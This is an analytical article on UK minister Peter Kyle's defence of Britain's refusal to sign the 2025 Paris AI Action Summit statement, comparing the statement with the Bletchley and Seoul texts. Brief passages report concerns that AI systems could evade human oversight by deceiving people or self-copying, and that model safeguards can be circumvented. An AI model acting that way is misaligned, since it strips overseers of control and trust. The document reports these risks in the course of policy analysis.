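# Peter Kyle's defence of the UK's refusal to sign the 2025 Paris AI summit declaration

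## The Paris summit and the statement Britain did not sign

On 11 February 2025 the United Kingdom and the United States declined to sign the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, which dozens of other governments endorsed at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that the British government said it refused because the text fell short on national security and on global governance, the coordination of AI rules and oversight among states and international bodies. Ministers and journalists also called the statement a declaration or a communiqué.

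Peter Kyle, the Labour MP for Hove and Portslade, was then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, the cabinet minister in charge of AI policy. He led for Britain in Paris. Prime Minister Keir Starmer did not attend, although the organisers had set aside one of the two days for heads of state and government. Kyle had run the department since Labour took office in July 2024 and had been its shadow secretary in opposition from September 2023, two months before Britain hosted the first summit in the series.

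Kyle no longer holds a government post. According to his GOV.UK biography, *The Rt Hon Peter Kyle MP*, he became Secretary of State for Business and Trade and President of the Board of Trade on 5 September 2025 and left on 20 July 2026, the day Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as Prime Minister. Kyle's local news site, Brighton and Hove News, reported his announcement that he was stepping down in *Hove MP leaves cabinet as Burnham becomes Prime Minister* (2026), while Young (2026) wrote in *Peter Kyle sacked, leaving SME late payment law without its champion* that Burnham dismissed him along with other ministers close to Starmer. Burnham also abolished the department Kyle had led at the time of the Paris summit. Jonathan Reynolds took on a joint business and science role, according to Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026).

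### From Bletchley Park to Paris

Britain began the summit series when Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative Prime Minister, hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The meeting was small and had a narrow subject. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, attendance was limited to 100 people representing 30 countries, mostly those with more advanced AI capabilities.

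The governments there agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a short political text about the risks of "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They accepted that these models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm through deliberate misuse or unintended loss of control, and resolved to study the risks together and build national policies around them. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the declaration, as did the European Union.

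South Korea hosted the next meeting, jointly with Britain, on 21 and 22 May 2024. The leaders' declaration at Seoul had only 11 signatories, counting the EU, and it set innovation and inclusion beside safety as aims. Together the two summits left some machinery behind. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* lists three pieces of it:

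- the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links the public bodies that study and test advanced models;
- the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review of the evidence on risk;
- the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies.

France changed the summit's scale and subject. More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries attended the Paris meeting, which President Emmanuel Macron co-chaired with India's Prime Minister, Narendra Modi. "Action" replaced "safety" in the summit's name, which CSIS reads as a move towards the adoption of AI. A briefing note for EU governments, the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025), described the scope as broader than that of the earlier summits and listed five topics: AI for the public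 interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The work begun at Bletchley and Seoul continued under "trust", and went from being the whole agenda in 2023 to about a fifth of it.

The French foreign ministry lists similar aims in France Diplomatie's *AI Action Summit*: wide access to independent, safe and reliable AI, a smaller environmental footprint, and effective and inclusive governance. Much of the rest of the summit concerned investment. France announced commitments of more than €109 billion for its AI sector over the following years, and Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, presented a programme meant to bring European public and private funding to €200 billion.

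Many people who had welcomed Bletchley disliked the result. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks, urged countries not to sign the Paris statement, which it found vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". CSIS also observes that the size of the gathering made consensus much harder. That is probably part of why the statement is general, since it had to be acceptable to Hungary, China, Rwanda and the Vatican alike. The summits have continued, with India hosting the next one in New Delhi in February 2026 and Switzerland due to host another in Geneva in 2027.

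### The text

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the French president's office released on 11 February, has six numbered paragraphs. Very little of it was written at the summit. The European Commission showed drafts to EU member states on 14, 21 and 31 January and submitted a final version on 4 February, a week before the leaders met. A copy dated 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is nearly word for word the same as the released text. The main difference is that participants were working towards "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" in the earlier version, but merely take note of discussions in international forums in the final one.

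After a preamble about the public interest and developing countries, the signatories affirm six priorities:

- making AI accessible, in order to reduce digital divides (the gaps between those who have the technology and those who do not);
- ensuring that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy, with international frameworks taken into account;
- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration;
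- encouraging uses of AI that are good for work, labour markets and sustainable growth;
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet;
- reinforcing international cooperation so as to coordinate governance.

The second priority includes "safe" and "secure" among its seven adjectives. Safety and security come up again in the fifth paragraph, where the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note the voluntary commitments launched there. In a footnote, the signatories limit the whole statement to civil applications of AI and describe this as in line with the practice of the previous summits.

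Three initiatives accompany the priorities. The largest is a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", meant to support freely usable digital resources and to help with data, computing power, training, auditing and finance. Nine countries founded it: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. On the same day, France announced a $400 million endowment for Current AI, a new foundation for AI "public goods" such as high-quality datasets and open-source tools.

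The signatories note that the summit was the first in the series to discuss energy, and they welcome an observatory on AI's energy impact with the International Energy Agency, the intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand. Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gave 10 April as the observatory's launch date and said it would gather data on AI's electricity needs. The third initiative is a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs, workplaces and training.

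In the statement, participants also reaffirm a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both come from the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that the UN General Assembly had already adopted.

### What a signature committed a state to

The Paris statement placed no legal obligations on its signatories. The European Commission told EU governments in advance that the summit's statements would take the form of a "non-binding instrument", a text that records a political intention but that no court or other state can enforce. The Paris statement contains no budget, deadline or reporting duty, and it sets no limit on what any company or government may build.

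The verbs match that status. Signatories "recognize", "underline", "commend" and "look forward". Only one sentence begins with "We will", and in it they undertake to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity and working on transparency. Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom organisation, welcomed that passage, but its *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* warned that the text did not commit anyone to concrete measures. CSIS similarly found comparatively few concrete actions.

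Signing also did not make a country a member of the initiatives. All the EU's member states voted for the text, but the record of the vote, the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), includes a statement in which Italy reserved the right to decide later whether to join the public-interest platform, because "there are not enough details about it available to date". Italy then signed the Paris statement. Australia joined the network of observatories on work, which its industry department calls a "voluntary platform", and the department lists joining as a separate step from signing.

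Britain did not sign the Paris statement, but the government told the BBC that it had signed other agreements at the summit, including ones on sustainability and cybersecurity. Climate Action lists Britain among the ten countries supporting the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, which France leads with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology.

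Signing therefore demanded little of a government and gained it little, but it did publicly tie the government to a set of priorities that other signatories could later quote back at it, for instance on market concentration or the UN panel. Britain likewise gave up no legal right or seat in any body by refusing, so its decision mattered mainly as a signal. The argument since has largely been about what it signalled and to whom.

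### Who signed

Published totals range from 57 to 61 countries because the official list is easy to miscount. The list that the Élysée released on 11 February numbers its countries from 1 to 58 but includes Estonia twice, so it names only 57. Lines 59 to 73 are bodies that are not states, including the UN, the OECD, the French university Sciences Po and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

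The list was also still open, and Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that, according to the Élysée, more countries might sign in the hours after the event. At least one did, as the version on the Canadian Prime Minister's website adds Cambodia. That version lists Estonia once and has 58 countries in total, followed by the European Union and the African Union Commission. The French text of the Canadian release, CNW's *Déclaration sur l'intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), is dated 12 February.

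Higher figures appeared within a day or two. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributed the figure of 61 to an Élysée statement, and on 13 February Climate Action also counted 61 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS, however, uses 61 for "countries and regional blocs" together, which would mean 59 countries if the blocs are the same two. The BBC's "60 countries" appears to be the Canadian list with its two blocs counted as countries. More states may well have joined after 12 February, but the best-supported figure based on named signatories is 58 countries on that date, plus the two regional bodies.

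It is easier to establish which countries signed than how many. The signatories included China, India, France, Japan, Canada, Australia, Brazil, South Korea, Singapore, South Africa, Ukraine and every EU member state. The United States and Britain were the only members of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, that did not sign. They were also the only holdouts among the ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group closer to Britain's own record on AI. The other eight founding members, all of which signed, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore.

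## What Kyle and the government said

Spokespeople gave the official reasons for the refusal on 11 February, and a junior minister added a remark that evening. Kyle gave his own account in the House of Commons the next day. Their reasons overlap, but some that people often credit to Kyle came from others.

| Date (2025) | Speaker | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before the summit | Peter Kyle | Democratic countries should lead in AI, and government has agency over it |
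| 10 February | Peter Kyle | Britain was negotiating; the US was an "unignorable force" |
| 11 February | Prime Minister's official spokesman | Britain would sign only what was in its national interests |
| 11 February | Government spokesperson | Too little practical clarity on global governance; harder questions about national security left open |
| 11 February | Number 10 spokesman | The text did not reflect British positions on "opportunity and security" |
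| 11 February | Feryal Clark, AI minister | Britain "didn't quite agree with" some areas |
| 12 February | Alex Norris, communities minister | The government decided on the basis of what was best for the British people |
| 12 February | Peter Kyle | National security prevented Britain from signing; Britain's interests come first |

### Before the decision

In an interview with the Guardian shortly before the summit, Kyle argued that democratic countries should lead in AI and that government has agency over the technology. Neither point is an objection to the Paris statement. The first might have given him a reason not to sign, since China did, but he did not mention China when he later explained the refusal to MPs.

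Kyle spoke to the news site Politico on 10 February, the first day of the summit, after American objections to the wording had become public. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* quotes him as saying that Britain "was in negotiations" and was "engaging fully with the French". He also called the United States an "unignorable force and one that we engage with absolutely". The quoted remarks include no complaint about the text.

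Kyle made two promises on the same day, according to a Times report carried by Storyfa as *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*. He said Britain would not soften its online safety rules to appease Washington, and would go ahead with mandatory testing of AI models, including those of American companies. Both measures place legal duties on companies, and the Paris statement contains nothing so demanding. Judging by what he was saying the day before, Kyle himself is therefore unlikely to have been motivated by a general dislike of AI regulation.

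### The official explanation on 11 February

The government's account became more specific over the day. While talks continued in Paris, the Prime Minister's official spokesman refused to comment on "live" discussions. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* quotes him telling reporters at Westminster, "We'll only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's ...". He added that Britain had worked with the French throughout. An early version of the BBC report quotes Downing Street as saying only that it "hadn't been able to agree all parts" of the declaration.

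In a longer statement that followed, the government said it agreed with "much of" the declaration but had not signed because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". The fullest version, in Storyfa, ends by calling security a vital part of AI's future and looking forward to further discussion. The BBC attributes the two reasons to a government spokesperson and the Times to the Prime Minister's official spokesman, but neither attributes them to Kyle.

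Both reasons are complaints that the statement did too little. The Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, concluded from them that Britain apparently found the text "too wishy-washy". If so, Britain might have signed a text that gave firmer detail on who would coordinate what and covered threats to national security more fully.

Number 10 also gave a reason that is harder to interpret. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), a Press Association report, quotes a spokesman as saying that the declaration "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security". While denying that the decision was about the United States, he described the national interest as "ensuring the balance between opportunity and security". "Opportunity" here most naturally means the economic gains from AI. The declaration could have upset that balance by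 neglecting security, as the longer statement suggested, or by hindering growth too much. The spokesman did not say which, so his phrase could include an economic objection that is absent from the two formal reasons.

Reporters asked whether the government was worried about upsetting France. The spokesman said no. He said Britain had always been clear about the need to have safety "baked into AI from the outset". According to the Times, he cited the government's continuing support for its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for serious risks.

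Feryal Clark, the junior minister for AI in Kyle's department, spoke to the regulatory news service MLex that evening. *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) quotes her as saying that "there were areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with". The spokesperson had objected to what the text left out, whereas Clark's words suggest that Britain also disliked something in it, though she may just have been speaking loosely.

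The communities minister, Alex Norris, defended the refusal on Sky News the next morning. According to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* (2025), he said that ministers decide on the basis of "what's best for the British people" and had done so here. He also played down Starmer's absence from Paris, saying the government "speak as one voice" whoever attends. Norris was not in the department that made the decision, and he added no detail about the declaration's text.

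### Kyle's answers in the Commons

Kyle took MPs' questions on 12 February at his department's regular session, where three MPs raised the summit. Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary debates, identifies the speakers, and its text of the answers matches the official record in Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2025).

Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP and the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which scrutinises Kyle's department, asked the most direct question. She said that the government's "failure to sign" might have concerned many people and asked Kyle to elaborate on the spokesperson's two reasons. Kyle began with what Britain had achieved in Paris and listed four other agreements. He then said that the government would always put the national interest and national security first. He told the House that security was "an issue that we wanted to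 raise at the summit" and one that "prevented us from signing the overall agreement".

This is the clearest reason Kyle gave, and the only one he tied directly to the decision. It answered only one of the two concerns Onwurah had put to him, and he did not address the other, global governance. He did not say which security issue he meant, and "wanted to raise" could mean either that other governments had rejected British wording or that the subject never got a proper hearing.

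David Reed, a Conservative, said that Starmer had just held talks on a defence and security partnership with the EU, yet Britain had chosen not to join EU countries in signing an agreement on AI. He asked Kyle to explain the "dissonance". Kyle congratulated Macron on "an incredible summit" and said that the government had signed up to and engaged with most of what the participants had negotiated, but that "in a few areas, we will put Britain's interests first". He added that a couple of other countries had not signed either, and that he had not heard Reed criticise them.

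"A few areas" is broader than national security, and Kyle named none of them. If security was the only obstacle, the question about a security partnership gave him an obvious chance to say so again. He may have just been giving a political opponent a short answer, but it does not quite match his earlier reply, since it implies several reasons for refusing instead of one.

The third MP, the Conservative Harriet Cross, focused more on Starmer's absence. She recalled his remark that countries would be either AI makers or AI takers, and suggested that by staying away he had shown Britain would be a taker. Kyle said nothing more about the text in his reply and cited the government's growth record: its AI plan, its use of AI tools across departments, and £30 billion of investment in digital and AI infrastructure since it took office.

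The four agreements that Kyle listed for Onwurah were:

- a coalition for sustainable AI;
- a network of observatories on AI and work, in which Britain joined the initial group of countries and international organisations;
- a statement on cyber-security, made with France;
- a statement on AI and gender, as part of an international partnership against gender-based online harassment and abuse.

The coalition is the best documented. It had 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, according to the French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). Kyle told MPs that the coalition would launch in the summer, but the ministry announced the launch on 11 February. By joining the work network, Britain took part in one of the Paris statement's initiatives while refusing to sign it.

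Kyle used the list to show that Britain had not walked away from the summit. Sustainability and the future of work were both priorities in the Paris statement, and Britain was evidently willing to cooperate on each, so it probably did not refuse to sign because the statement covered them.

### Growth and the AI Opportunities Action Plan

The "opportunity" half of Number 10's phrase refers to a policy that Kyle had presented to MPs a month earlier. In July 2024 he had asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, to work out how Britain could gain more from AI. The result was the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published on 13 January 2025. It has 50 recommendations, and ministers accepted all of them. Kyle's statement that day, also in Parallel Parliament (2025), set out the main commitments:

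- raising Britain's publicly controlled computing capacity for AI at least twentyfold by 2030;
- setting up a team to support promising British AI companies, with help in getting computing power, data and staff;
- finding a private partner for a large data centre, which would start at 100 megawatts and might grow to 500;
- creating AI growth zones, where developers of data centres would get faster planning approval and better access to power.

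Kyle's argument was partly about money and partly about influence. He told MPs that a handful of frontier AI companies were set to have "outsized global influence", and that Britain had only a short time to secure a stake. He argued that the country therefore had to help make the technology and needed large AI firms of its own. This makes the claim in the Guardian interview that government has agency over AI somewhat more concrete, because a state with no firms or computing power of its own would have less agency.

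The government opened bidding for the AI growth zones on 10 February, as the summit began. According to the UK government's *Government fires starting gun on AI Growth Zones*, the ideal site had at least 500 megawatts of power available or a credible plan to reach that level. Officials said that was roughly the demand of two million homes. They particularly wanted former industrial areas and sites near nuclear reactors, wind farms or other large energy projects. Culham in Oxfordshire, home of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, was to be the first zone. Councils and companies had until 28 February to express interest, and the UK government's *AI Growth Zones* (2025) gives 30 April as the opening date for formal applications.

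Kyle took this policy to Paris. In the press release, he promised to tell other governments and AI companies at the summit that Britain was leaving "no stone unturned" in pursuing growth and better public services, and his department said he would use the talks to seek investment. On 12 February, he told the Commons that the companies he had met were "genuinely excited" about the plan.

But nobody in government explained how the Paris statement would have hindered any of it. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, came closer to an explanation. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, told the BBC that UKAI questioned how to balance environmental responsibility with the industry's growing need for energy. A government planning 500-megawatt zones could well have shared that worry. However, Britain joined a coalition on this subject in the same week, and Kyle listed it first among his achievements,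 so it seems unlikely that the environmental language alone kept Britain from signing.

### What Kyle meant by security

Kyle spoke at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy, on 14 February. He did not mention the Paris statement, so connecting the speech to the refusal is an inference. It is a reasonable one because two days earlier he had given national security as the reason for refusing, without defining the term. In the speech (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*), he used the term to cover four kinds of danger.

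The most serious of the deliberate misuses was help with chemical and biological weapons. Kyle said that in 2024 AI models had performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time. Such scores suggest that expert knowledge was becoming easier to obtain, but they do not show that a model could help someone build a weapon, which also takes materials and practical skill. The government's testing institute, which Kyle renamed the AI Security Institute that day, would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess which of the models' scientific abilities had both peaceful and military uses.

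Kyle also warned about cyber-attacks. He said state-sponsored hackers were already using AI to write malicious code and find weaknesses in computer systems, which made their attacks more sophisticated and efficient.

Kyle also treated crime as a security matter. He described a fraud in which attackers used live deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people, on a video call to steal $25 million. He said reports of AI-generated images of child sexual abuse had quadrupled in a year, citing the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such material and works to remove it. He announced a new team in the institute to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office.

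The last danger was loss of human control, in which the AI system itself is the threat, even without a malicious user. Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, the evidence review that began at Bletchley Park. He noted that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human instruction, were beginning to appear. He said that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic", especially in the case of artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches humans at most intellectual work.

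Weak safeguards made all four more pressing. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add other safeguards, but Kyle said that people could get around those of every model the institute had tested. He called the protections "not currently sufficient".

These are much the same risks that governments had discussed at Bletchley Park. They also fit the spokesperson's phrase about the challenge that AI poses to national security, because in each case AI creates the threat or makes an existing one worse. The inference has limits, though, because Kyle's purpose in Munich was to announce the institute's new name and work. He repeated most of his account to Parliament ten days later, in a written statement that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025). He did not say on either occasion what Britain had wanted the Paris text to contain.

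Kyle also argued in the speech that businesses will adopt AI only if they can trust it, so the faster a government deals with the risks, the sooner people can benefit. He said testing was "not a barrier to market access". On this view, "opportunity and security" support each other, and a statement that neglected security would also be bad for growth. Number 10, by contrast, spoke of a balance, which suggests that a government must trade one off against the other.

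### The case at its strongest

No one in government set out the whole argument in one place, but a good version can be assembled from these statements. Advanced AI was becoming more capable in areas relevant to weapons and cyber-attacks, and its safeguards did not hold. Britain had started the summit series to deal with such risks, but the Paris text did not address them in any depth. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, called the summit a setback for managing AI risk worldwide, at a time when developers themselves were warning of misuse and accidents. Signing would have helped to present the text as an adequate response, and refusing did not stop Britain from joining the specific agreements it supported.

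The weakest part of the argument is the claim that signing would have done harm, because Britain could have signed a non-binding text and kept pressing for more on security. The argument also depends on Britain having asked for something definite and failed to get it. Clark wrote in March, in an answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that Britain had "worked hard" to agree suitable text. But neither she nor any other speaker quoted the wording Britain had proposed or identified a sentence it could not accept.

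Kyle himself gave two of the reasons, national security and the broader principle that Britain's interests come first. The complaint about global governance and the phrase about balancing opportunity and security came from spokespeople. Onwurah put the governance complaint to Kyle in the Commons, but he did not adopt it.

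## Whether the stated reasons fit the text

The government's formal reasons were that the Paris statement lacked practical detail on global governance and left out the harder questions about national security. Both are easy to check because the statement is only six paragraphs long. Britain had also signed the Bletchley Park and Seoul declarations, which show what it had been willing to accept before.

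### Global governance

The fourth paragraph of the AI Action Summit statement covers governance in four sentences. The signatories recognise the need for dialogue and cooperation. They underline the need for "a global reflection" on many subjects, including safety, innovation, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. They take note of discussions in international forums. They reaffirm their commitment to the UN dialogue and scientific panel, and to aligning existing efforts to avoid duplication.

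The signatories do not say who would lead the reflection, when it would end or what it should produce. In the third paragraph they acknowledge existing work by the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, the G7 and several other bodies, but they do not say which body should handle which subject, and someone has to decide that to avoid duplication. The complaint about "practical clarity" therefore describes the paragraph accurately.

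The organisers had done some of the groundwork for something clearer. Abhishek Singh, an Indian official, and Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, chaired a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. Singh and Verdier report in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group met for seven months and mapped the subjects that AI governance should cover. It then compiled a review of existing initiatives, based on declarations by the organisations running them. The group's rapporteurs chose not to publish the review because they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to verify those declarations. Talks on how to make different countries' standards and policies work together were inconclusive.

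The drafters dropped the mapping sentence from the AI Action Summit text after 7 February. It was the text's only reference to this effort. The wording that replaced it was already in a draft dated 30 January, which the AI news site Transformer published in its report *Leaked*. The drafters either added the mapping sentence and then removed it, or had two versions in circulation.

The other changes after 7 February were small. The drafters filled in the names of the nine founders of the public-interest platform and added a footnote linking the proposed dialogues to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital development.

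*Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported on 4 February that the organisers were scaling back their ambitions on governance. The drafts also gave the UN more prominence and the OECD less. Britain might well have disliked that shift, since the OECD is a much smaller group of mostly wealthy democracies, and Kyle had said that democracies should lead in AI. But no minister made that argument in public.

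The governance complaint explains the refusal less well, because Britain had signed something similar nine months earlier. The UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) aimed to strengthen cooperation through the UN, the G7, the G20, the OECD and other bodies, again without saying which would do what. It also welcomed the UN talks that led to the Global Digital Compact and endorsed inclusivity, gender diversity and environmentally sustainable technology. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government signed that declaration, so Labour ministers were free to set a higher standard, but they never said they were doing so.

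Britain's refusal also had no visible effect on the most concrete item in the paragraph, the UN dialogue on AI governance. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, the first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. Before the Paris summit, the UN had already committed to holding the dialogue.

### National security

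The security complaint fits the text better. The word "security" does not appear in the Paris statement, though "secure" appears twice in lists of adjectives. "Risks" appears once, where the signatories promise to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity, broadly the reliability of what people read and see. In the rest of the fifth paragraph, on trust and safety, they mostly praise the earlier summits. They do not mention weapons, cyber-attacks or loss of control over AI systems.

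Governments had gone much further at Bletchley Park. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they said they were "especially concerned" about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), from the same meeting, records that a smaller group of governments and ten AI companies agreed to work together on testing new models for risks including those to national security. The governments in that group included France, Germany, Japan and the United States.

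The Seoul summit produced more detail. Besides the leaders' declaration, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed their own statement, which appears in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

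The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would become severe unless someone reduced them. They hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. The UK Government put these thresholds near the top of its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Paris signatories did not mention them. Thresholds are the most concrete possible meaning of "harder questions", because governments had already agreed to bring the subject to Paris.

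| | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul ministerial statement | Paris statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit to civil uses | None | None, but some passages cover only "commercially or publicly available" models | Yes, in a footnote |
| Cyber risks | Named as a special concern | Not named | Not named |
| Biological risks | Named as a special concern | Chemical and biological weapons | Not named |
| Loss of control | Named | Named, with examples | Not named |
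| Next steps on safety | Shared research and national policies based on risk | Joint testing guidelines and proposals on thresholds | Continued work on information integrity and transparency |

The Paris declaration roughly reversed the priorities in Britain's original plan for the summits. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK Government's guide to the Bletchley meeting, focused on misuse, such as biological or cyber-attacks, and on loss of control. It left misinformation, bias and the automation of jobs to other international bodies. The declaration covered information integrity and work, but neither misuse nor loss of control.

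The earlier summits do not support the government's case on every point. The Bletchley Declaration also lacks the phrase "national security", and the Seoul leaders' declaration names no biological or cyber threat. At both summits, however, a companion document dealt with severe risks. The wider group at Paris issued no equivalent, although Britain and France issued their own statement on cyber-security.

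The footnote limiting the Paris statement to civil uses might seem to explain why it omits security. The signatories describe the limit as "in line with the approach of previous Summits", yet neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul texts contain it. Their description is still a reasonably fair account of what those summits discussed. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*, a speech to the House of Lords on 19 April 2024, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes called Bletchley a great success but noted that it "did not involve defence" (Parallel Parliament, 2024). In the same debate, the committee behind the report urged Britain to lead by example in international work on regulating autonomous weapons.

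But a statement about civil AI can address threats to national security. Someone who uses a commercial chatbot to help make a biological weapon is misusing a civil product, the kind of case the Seoul ministers had in mind. The drafters in Paris could have kept the footnote and still covered most of the dangers that Kyle described in Munich three days after the summit.

Kyle told MPs that national security had prevented Britain from signing. He probably did not mean that the statement would restrict Britain's armed forces, because the footnote excluded military uses and the statement was not binding. The only hint of a military subject is the fourth paragraph's mention of humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, and no minister publicly objected to that.

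The drafts show no trace of a British proposal on security. The fifth paragraph is identical in the version of 30 January, the EU's copy of 7 February and the final text. If Britain asked for stronger language in that period, the drafters rejected it, perhaps because the request came too late. According to the Council of the European Union, all the member states had endorsed the text by the evening of 6 February, and a major change might have meant consulting them again. But the unchanged text is equally consistent with Britain having asked for nothing specific.

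### Whether a vague text is a reason to refuse

People outside government were calling the text empty before Britain refused to sign it. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the leaked draft contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes" and lacked anything concrete on technical research or government testing. He suggested that Britain should consider declining to sign, but only if signing proved to be against American interests. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called the draft a wasted opportunity.

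The final version also drew criticism. *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement* (Carroll, 2025) quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who called the promise to achieve safety through an open and inclusive process "completely meaningless". In the same report, Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a London think tank, listed dangers that deserved attention: hacking, AI systems running out of control, and help for terrorists who want biological weapons. His list is close to the one Kyle gave in Munich.

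Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, was harsher in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, calling the leaked text "vague" and "fluffy", with only a cursory allusion to the aims of Bletchley. He also wrote that presentations on security threats had to take place in hotels around Paris, and that the organisers put discussion of the International AI Safety Report in a back room. This supports one reading of Kyle's answer to MPs, that Britain had trouble getting security discussed at all.

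Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet went further in a RUSI commentary, arguing that Britain's refusal, together with its continued spending on AI safety, could be a sign that it wanted to defend the legacy of Bletchley. This is the most favourable reading of the decision, but it relies on taking the government's explanation at face value.

Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, said in the charity's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the government risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on safe and trustworthy AI. Full Fact had a particular interest in the text because it wanted stronger action against AI-generated misinformation, and information integrity was the one risk that the signatories had promised to keep addressing. Dudfield's warning was a prediction, and he did not cite any government or company that had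 lost confidence in Britain.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with. That is unsurprising if the government objected only to omissions. But his point does apply to the "areas" that Feryal Clark, the AI minister, said Britain did not quite agree with, because she did not name them.

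Those who found the text weak did not necessarily support the refusal to sign it. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, found no substantial safety commitments in the statement. But its paper *The Paris Summit* also said that the American and British decisions not to sign raised serious questions about the future of global AI governance.

There is a respectable case for refusing to sign a weak text, because a government that signs every statement makes it easier for the next host to offer a weaker one. Britain had more reason than most to care about this because it founded the summit series. Refusing to sign can also put pressure on later hosts, but only if they know what would have persuaded the government to sign.

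The case for signing is that a statement without tasks or deadlines could hardly have damaged British security. Britain could also have signed and recorded a reservation, as Italy did. But Britain's complaint was broader than Italy's, which concerned a single initiative that countries could join later.

On balance, the vagueness of the text makes the refusal defensible but doesn't explain it. The government was right that the statement contained almost nothing about security. To show that this was why it refused, ministers would have had to say what they had wanted instead, which members of both Houses asked them over several months.

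### Parliament's requests for details

On 12 February, the day Kyle answered questions in the Commons, a peer asked in a written question whether the government intended to suggest any amendments to the declaration. Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied on 26 February. His answer, published on Parallel Parliament, repeats almost word for word the two reasons given on the day of the refusal and says that Britain had worked "incredibly closely" with the French. He did not propose an amendment or say whether the government had one in mind.

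On 7 March, Clark answered another question, about how the decision might affect Britain's international reputation, but did not assess the effect. According to her answer in Parallel Parliament, Britain had wanted text that reflected its "commitment to balance opportunity with security", but could not agree on "all parts" of the declaration. She then listed forums in which Britain remained active, including the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN. The signatories had acknowledged all of these in Paris, so Britain evidently had no general objection to working through them.

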